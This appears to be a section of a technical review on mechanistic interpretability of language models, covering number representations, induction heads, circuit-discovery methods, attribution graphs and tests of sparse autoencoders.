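Researchers have repeatedly found circular representations of numbers in language models, which is one reason to believe that these models use the clock algorithm. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and found that they represented numbers with the same dominant frequencies. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is weaker evidence for the clock algorithm than it seems.

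Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text. A transformer and an LSTM (an older design for processing sequences) both developed strong periodic patterns in their representations of numbers, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read a number's last digit from each network's representations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for the transformer and no better than chance for the LSTM, even though the LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern.

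A periodic pattern only shows that numbers with different last digits differ on average. Numbers that end in 3 may have a different average position from those that end in 4, while the individual numbers overlap too much for a simple classifier to separate them. The periodic patterns appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn with the same overall frequencies, the patterns remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

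Fu and colleagues list the 2023 clock study among works that inferred too much from periodic patterns. This is a little unfair, because that study also used extensive ablations, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching. The criticism applies better to the general claim that models with similar patterns must work in similar ways. Fu and colleagues did find that remainders are easy to read in language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so large models do hold this information in a usable form. Testing whether a model uses it for a particular calculation still requires an intervention.

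Adding to months, weekdays or hours is modular addition, so these tasks allow a more direct comparison with the toy networks. Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses base-10 addition for them, rather than putting the twelve months on one circle and using the clock unchanged. To find the month three months after November, it would presumably add 11 and 3 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanism as several circles, with periods from 2 to 100, each ambiguous on its own. A circle with period 5, for example, cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 9. So this large model has circles similar to the toy networks' but uses them in a different procedure.

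The models' mistakes also differ between tasks and between families. According to earlier work by Wen and colleagues, wrong digits in long additions are often off by one because noise causes a wrong carry. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this explanation on multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and it fitted the errors worse than a flat line. Of the wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. We would expect this if the circle with period 2 were more reliable than the one with period 10. But small models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such effect, perhaps because they were wrong so often that they were close to guessing.

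*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers and write the answer digit by digit, their activations form groups according to the digit the model is about to write, and within each group according to the carry from the column to the right. This is closer to the method taught in school than the pathways in Haiku are.

### Digits, words and code

If a model had a single procedure for addition, we would expect it to use the same parts whether a sum appeared in digits, words or code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of neurons shared across formats in three Llama 3 models. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected the failure more than 97% of the time.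 This may be weaker evidence of a shared procedure than it seems, because these neurons are in the layers where the answer forms, so the copying could simply have transferred the answer.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found less sharing in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models' median accuracy was 87% for sums in digits but only 36% for sums in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. About a quarter of the most important units for digits were also among the most important for English words. Models with more overlap did better on the English sums, and a model that barely used its circuit for digits on a sum in words almost always got that sum wrong.

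These results are compatible, because Naganna and colleagues identified the neurons using only sums that the models answered correctly. When a model succeeds, it seems to use many of the same neurons in every format, but it often fails to use them. Neither study identifies the algorithm. As de Varda and colleagues point out, knowing that a model uses the same units for two formats does not reveal what those units compute.

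Interpretability tools can also fail when the format of the text changes. Štefánik and colleagues trained classifiers to read numbers from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Classifiers trained on artificial sums worked on other sums but not on numbers in ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both. A tool can therefore fail because its training examples were too artificial, even if the model's size stays the same.

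### Induction heads

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses modular addition alongside another well-known toy algorithm, the induction head, which is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Zorbin Hale" appears in a text and "Zorbin" appears again later, the head raises the score of "Hale", even if the name was never in the training data.

Elhage and other researchers worked out the mechanism in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. In the first layer, one head adds information about the previous token to each token, so "Hale" carries the information that it follows "Zorbin". In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Zorbin" uses this information to find "Hale" and copies it to the output. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head depends on the first head's output.

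In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave the same way in much larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters. The heads appeared during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at in-context learning (using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts). Ablations supported a causal link in the small models, but the evidence in the large ones was mostly that the two changes happened together. Even so, people usually summarize the work as showing that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning, as Kantamneni and Tegmark do in their review of earlier work.

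In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt tested this claim in twelve language models. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Ablating function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much predictions improve over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with a few examples. Induction heads are a toy-network mechanism that reappears in larger models, but they explain less of how those models learn from examples than researchers first thought.

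### Parts without the whole

Circular representations of numbers, separate handling of rough size and last digit, and small reusable calculations all appear in large models doing addition. But no known procedure combines them to explain nearly all of how a large model adds, the way the five frequencies together explain nearly all of what the toy network does.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the clock algorithm from the toy network and tested whether it fitted GPT-J. Toy networks are therefore a valuable source of hypotheses about large models, but a search guided by a toy result is only weak evidence that the interpretability methods themselves work on large models.

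## Do methods for finding circuits still work on large models?

Circuit finding doesn't require a known algorithm, unlike the search for the clock algorithm in GPT-J. A researcher chooses a behaviour, then intervenes on the model to find the parts that produce it. These methods have found parts that affect the chosen behaviour in models with tens of billions of parameters, but explanations of their functions have been less reliable.

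### From a behaviour to a circuit

The best-known test case is indirect-object identification. After "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary handed a drink to", a language model should predict "John". The researcher needs a measure of this behaviour, such as the logit difference, which is the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary". The researcher also needs a contrasting prompt that is almost the same but no longer favours John over Mary, such as one that changes the second "Mary" to "Anna". *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, with corrupted prompts that change a fact or a rule but keep the format and length.

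The researcher then divides the model into units, usually attention heads and MLP layers, and patches them one at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that patching takes three runs: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one that copies a unit's activation from one prompt's run into the other's. If the copy hardly changes the logit difference, the researcher discards the unit. The remaining units are the proposed circuit.

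To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives everything outside the circuit its corrupted value. A common score is

faithfulness score = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(model) − m(corrupted))

Here m is the chosen measure. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 when every part is corrupted and 3 when only the circuit is intact, the score is 0.75. Despite its name, the score compares only outputs, not how the network computes them. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that push the output away from the right answer.

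A second test is to ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. Small circuits rarely pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC, which works on connections instead of whole units. The residual stream links every part to every later one, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail. ACDC works backwards from the output, corrupting each connection in turn and permanently removing it if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold.

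One of the tests used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the connections covered all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had identified.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. On the indirect-object task, an early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference, which ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run and was sometimes above the full model's value and sometimes below it. Conmy and colleagues therefore preferred to compare the model's whole probability distribution before and after each removal. But on a task involving Python documentation, a task-specific measure worked better. They also ran ACDC and two rival methods on networks they had reset to remove the trained ability. The rivals sometimes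 still produced circuits that scored well, so a good score can come from the search itself.

ACDC needs a separate run for each connection, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is how steeply the output measure responds to a small change in the activation.

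In the distance network, such an estimate can be close or far off. When a rises from 25 to 81 and b stays at 144, the true output rises by 2, from 13 to 15. The gradient at the starting point is 1/26, so the estimated change is 56/26, or about 2.15. But if b is 0 and a rises from 1 to 100, the estimated change is 49.5 and the true change is 9. Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, averages the gradient at several points between the two values, which corrects much of this error but requires more runs.

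### Networks with a known circuit

Conmy and colleagues compared most of their results with circuits that people had found by hand, and those circuits may contain unnecessary connections and lack important ones. Researchers can know the circuit exactly if they build the network themselves with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. On two Tracr networks, ACDC recovered the whole circuit at every threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros. It did poorly on both when it instead used activations from corrupted inputs, the method Conmy and colleagues generally prefer.

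The perfect result is weak evidence about trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, no features are in superposition, and the program uses only a small part of the available space. Replacing an activation with zero probably works so well because unused parts are normally zero already.

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Their weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the weights of Tracr's networks do. To make each transformer, Gupta and colleagues assign each step of a program to a part of a new network, then train the network to respond to patching as the program does. If copying a value from another input changes the program's answer from 3 to 5, the corresponding copy in the network must do so too. They also patch the parts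 outside the circuit and penalize any change in the output, because without this penalty those parts took over some of the computation.

Tests on the InterpBench networks showed differences between methods that earlier tests had not. When the reference circuits came from people, ACDC had done about as well as subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Integrated gradients did as well as ACDC, while plain edge attribution patching did badly. That poor result may not apply to other networks, because the special training had left these with very small gradients, which hurts methods that rely on them.

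InterpBench also suggests a possible problem with the usual test of a circuit. When Gupta and colleagues kept the known circuit and set everything else to its average value, two of the networks still scored about 96%, but one that outputs a number scored 0%. Its score rose to 84% when they allowed errors of up to 0.25 instead of 0.05, so small disturbances in many parts had evidently added up. Either the test can reject a true circuit, or the training had not confined the computation to the circuit as completely as intended.

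Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so it has too few features to need superposition. Gupta and colleagues present the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method will work on large models, because they use the same parts for many tasks.

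### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the "John and Mary" task. In outline, some heads detect that "Mary" has appeared twice. Others use this to stop the last group of heads, the name movers, from attending to "Mary". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "John", to the output. With the rest of the heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

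This was the first detailed circuit for a natural-language task in a model not trained specifically for that task, and it became the standard reference for automated methods. With suitable settings, ACDC found a smaller circuit that could still solve the task and whose heads all belonged to the published circuit. But it missed the negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer, unless its threshold was very small. A search for parts that improve the model's performance tends to discard parts that reduce it, even though both affect what the model does.

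Gupta and colleagues later patched each part of GPT-2 small on 10,000 examples. Patching some heads outside the published circuit changed the answer more often than patching some heads inside it. Patching the first MLP layer changed the answer on 99.9% of the examples, but the published circuit omits that layer because the original study did not investigate it. The omission leaves the circuit incomplete, though it doesn't contradict the account of the heads. Anyone who uses the circuit as ground truth will penalize a method for correctly finding that layer.

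### Seventy billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind that is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The paper studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about chance, while the largest version was right 68% of the time. The behaviour could therefore be studied only in the large model.

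The researchers first calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer adds directly to the score of the correct answer's letter. Out of 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into a run on another, the model gave the first question's answer, with most of its normal accuracy. So the methods for locating parts worked at this scale, at least for the last steps of the computation. The researchers deliberately did not study how the model knows which answer is true, and they gave only preliminary evidence about earlier steps.

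The circuit includes "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Information in the model flows only forwards, so its representation of the "B" in front of an answer can't contain anything about that answer. The model must therefore work out the right answer elsewhere and then match it to a letter. Lieberum and colleagues found that other heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it to form their queries.

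For these heads, they reduced the queries and keys to just three dimensions without any loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and then tested this by altering the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | Little change |
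| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The test with numbers is hard to interpret because Chinchilla did badly on those questions even without any intervention. The test with random letters is more informative. If the heads used only positions in a list, the choice of letters should not have mattered, so the three dimensions must also contain something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that Chinchilla may have seen few lists with random labels during training. That could explain why the heads work this way, but the explanation based on position is still only partly right, even though compressing the heads caused no loss on normal questions.

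No comparable study covers every step of such a behaviour in a model this large. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) ranks methods on several tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best at finding circuits. The ranking is useful for choosing a method, but the true circuits in ordinary language models are unknown, so for those models it is based on how well the circuits reproduce the models' behaviour. Researchers have many methods to compare, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes 13 discovery algorithms and six kinds of evaluation.

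### Replacing the neurons

A circuit made of heads and MLP layers can only be as clear as those units, and each of them does many jobs. Anthropic's attribution graphs use smaller units. Researchers first train a transcoder, a second network that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output with only a few active features. In the version that *Circuit Tracing* introduced, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The predicted output of the third layer, for example, is

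ŷ₃ = V₁₃a₁ + V₂₃a₂ + V₃₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations in the first three layers, and each matrix V turns one layer's features into a contribution to the third layer's output. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes active features. Replacing the MLP outputs with these predictions gives the replacement model.

The replacement is far from exact. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. They did not report the same figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but other measures were worse for the larger model:

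| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features available | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error for Haiku was nearly twice as large, even with three times as many features to choose from and more of them active at once.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each head attends to the same words as in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. These changes make the connections between features linear. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the incoming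 connections to a feature add up to its total input. The attribution graph shows these connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of its nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Haiku leads from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one, but the experiment confirmed an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

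More systematic tests gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of ablating the first fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). But when the researchers changed an activation in both models, the effects were similar one layer later and differed more with each further layer. In the case studies, they usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

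### What the graphs leave out

Frozen attention is one reason the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer mainly to the "B" that labels the right option, but does not show how the model chose that option. Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained this step in Chinchilla by studying attention heads.

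The same problem occurs with induction, the best-understood mechanism from toy transformers. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to that word. In this respect, the method explains less than the work on two-layer networks did, although it works at a larger scale. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that this could count as a step backwards from earlier methods.

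Error terms can also hide the computation. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. A safety auditor would most want an explanation for unusual prompts like this. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe. They defend the case studies as existence proofs that certain mechanisms occur in a production model, and compare the method to an early microscope.

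### Newer models and better replacements

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight high-end processors. On that model and GPT-2, its graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran through features rather than error terms. Both models are much smaller than Haiku, so these results don't show that error is no longer a problem at scale.

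*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, with transcoders and used no error terms, so the transcoders' errors were visible in the pictures. The pictures kept the layout, main shapes and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

It is less clear that transcoders are worth training. *Circuit Tracing* found them much better than the model's own neurons with all weak activations set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested several other ways of making the neurons sparse. It found that transcoders approximated the output of individual MLP layers reasonably well, but replacing all the layers with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any of the neuron versions did. The paper's subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Using the neurons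 directly would also avoid some of the risk that the replacement computes its answers differently from the original. The experiments include transcoders for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, so researchers are at least applying these tools to current designs.

### Why explanations fall short

Chinchilla's random letters illustrate a wider problem with narrow prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the circuit a search finds can depend strongly on the dataset, the measure and the contrasting prompt. Superposition makes this worse, because features that share the same heads and neurons may be inactive on the chosen prompts and active on others. Some researchers would therefore rather train a toy network on the narrow task, where nothing else can be hidden. But a toy network can't answer questions about a particular model,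 such as why it behaves strangely on certain inputs. To address the dependence on prompts, the animacy study checks whether its circuits stay stable across samples and carry over to related tasks. Barez and colleagues instead describe finding a separate circuit for each prompt. This works even for complex user requests, but it doesn't show which parts of the explanation apply to the next request.

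**Compensation by other parts** makes it hard to measure each part's importance separately. In Chinchilla, the two heads that added most to the right letter's score mattered much less when Lieberum and colleagues patched them and let later layers respond. They suggest that this may be self-repair, that later layers may reduce overconfidence, or that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects. *Circuit Tracing* argues that researchers should not require every part of an explanation to be necessary, because several mechanisms often contribute to the same answer. Dropping this requirement is reasonable, but it removes one of the two tests that could show an explanation to be wrong.

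When **the work is spread over many parts**, a correct description of each part may still not explain the behaviour. Some of Chinchilla's attention heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. None of these heads can choose the answer alone, but Lieberum and colleagues point out that a group of them might. Studying smaller units, such as features, does not remove the problem. The *Circuit Tracing* team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made the features even more specific. The researchers work around this by grouping related features by hand, and none of the automatic methods they tried could replace their judgement.

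That adds to the **labour per prompt**. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. The transcoder only has to be trained once, and AI systems can already write labels for features, so the labour should fall. Checking the labels may be harder to automate. When the *Circuit Tracing* team labelled Haiku's addition features from examples of ordinary text, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They could check what each addition feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but there is no such complete list of inputs for a feature involved in refusing requests.

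## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features of a large model?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers analyze a model using learned directions instead of polysemantic neurons. They have found millions of directions in production models, many of them easy to interpret. But in tests where researchers know the true features, SAEs often miss most of the rare ones, and the usual quality metrics don't reveal this.

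### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition motivates the method. Because most features are absent at any moment, each set of activations should be a sum of only a few feature directions. An SAE is trained to recover these directions from many such sums. It learns a large set of directions, called the dictionary, and rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them.

The SAE's first layer, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes how strongly each direction is present. The second layer, the decoder, adds the directions up again:

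fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is its strength. Training sets the directions, the weights wᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b. Researchers call each unit i a latent, which leaves open whether it matches a feature that the model uses. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so it favours using few latents. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without making the code sparser.

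Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. When only the second feature is present, at strength 0.7, the two activations are −0.35 and 0.61, and neither activation alone identifies the feature. An SAE with the right three directions can set the second latent to 0.7 and the others to zero.

The penalty makes the latent slightly weaker than the feature it represents. For one feature of strength t, the loss is (t − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.7 gets a latent of strength 0.6. As Barez and colleagues explain, several newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller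 dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself.

### From synthetic data to Claude

In an early test, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) made artificial activations by adding up a few known directions at a time, then checked whether an SAE could find those directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) and found that the SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, as long as the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

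In 2023, researchers moved on to small language models. In a one-layer transformer, Anthropic found latents for particular kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. Nobody knew the model's true features, so Anthropic checked that each latent responded specifically to the text its label described.

The main worry was that the method would not scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Many responded to the same idea in several languages and in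 images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Turning latents up or down changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their labels.

So the method runs on a production model and finds readable directions there. Templeton and colleagues left open whether these are the model's own features, because they had no rigorous way to check. They also chose their main examples for having simple interpretations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had only roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

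### A harder test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic data. They placed 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They measured recovery by comparing each true feature with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

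In the first version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 features out of 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the second version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

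An SAE can ignore the rarer half of the features and still achieve a good reconstruction, because those features account for so few of the occurrences. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

Earlier synthetic tests were easier because they typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. With 100 dimensions, a ratio of 2 gives 200 features, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 of them. A ratio of 32 gives 3,200 features and about 10⁵² ways to choose 20. In both cases, the SAE must infer which features are active from only 100 numbers. With so many possible explanations, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data nearly as well as the right one. Success on the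 earlier tests showed that SAEs can work, but not that they would work at the ratios researchers later used.

The new test may be too hard because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas a typical SAE in the same paper's language-model experiments has one active latent for every 14. But TopK's 99.9% shows that the task is solvable at this density, at least when all features are equally common. Korznikov and colleagues also made the features independent of one another, which real features are not. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions and the other three did much worse. These results mean that 71% of variance explained, or the 65% reported for Claude, is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found. They don't mean that SAEs find only 7% to 9% of the features in a real model.

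### Random parts, similar scores

For language models, researchers must rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores can detect a bad SAE by training SAEs with parts that could not learn properly. One kind had random directions that never changed. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had random encoder weights, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each latent.

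They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with normal SAEs on four scores:

- **Variance explained** measures the reconstruction.
- **Interpretability** tests whether a language model can describe a latent well enough for another model to predict which texts activate it.
- **Probing** measures how well the single most relevant latent detects a concept, such as positive sentiment.
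- **Causal editing** tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B, directions near random start | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
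| Gemma-2-2B, random directions | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, random encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, fully trained | 80.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, directions near random start | 69.9% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, random directions | 42.6% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B, random encoder | 42.4% | 0.71 | 0.49 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start.

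Korznikov and colleagues found that the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They conclude that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones, but this is too strong for the two kinds with completely random parts, which reconstruct the activations far worse.

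The third kind comes closest, but its directions are only partly random. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it can learn a good deal. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3. On Gemma-2-2B, this change cut the variance explained to 69.1%, but the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score only to 0.68. The directions' freedom to move therefore explains some of the good reconstruction but little of the good scores on probing and causal editing.

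Causal editing is a poor test of SAEs on Llama-3-8B. The score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One JumpReLU SAE with random directions explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

The synthetic result for TopK did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B either. There, the partly random TopK SAEs competed with the trained TopK SAE about as well as the partly random SAEs of other designs competed with their trained counterparts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

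### Readable latents in an untrained model

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it should find little to interpret. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the resulting models, and had a language model describe a sample of latents and score the descriptions.

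For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token got fresh random activations each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and Anthropic's 2023 study also found a clear difference in its one-layer transformer. The evaluation therefore worked on small models but stopped working on larger ones.

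One likely reason is that the text already has a sparse structure. If the inputs are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features. A random network can therefore pass on simple properties, such as which word is present, and an SAE can find them.

Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average interpretability score can't show that SAEs find something real in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real there.

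### Splitting and absorption

Even when an SAE finds a real feature, it may split that feature across several latents. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry in a larger dictionary. Splitting is often harmless, since the parts are still easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a worse problem, in which a general latent fails to activate on examples that a more specific latent covers.

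For example, every time the word "short" appears, the feature "starts with S" is present too. If the two features' directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, using a separate latent for each gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by building "starts with S" into the latent for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word.

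Chanin and colleagues first showed this with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, so this test alone would have missed the problem. When they made the data slightly more realistic by having one feature occur only together with another, the SAE merged the two in just this way.

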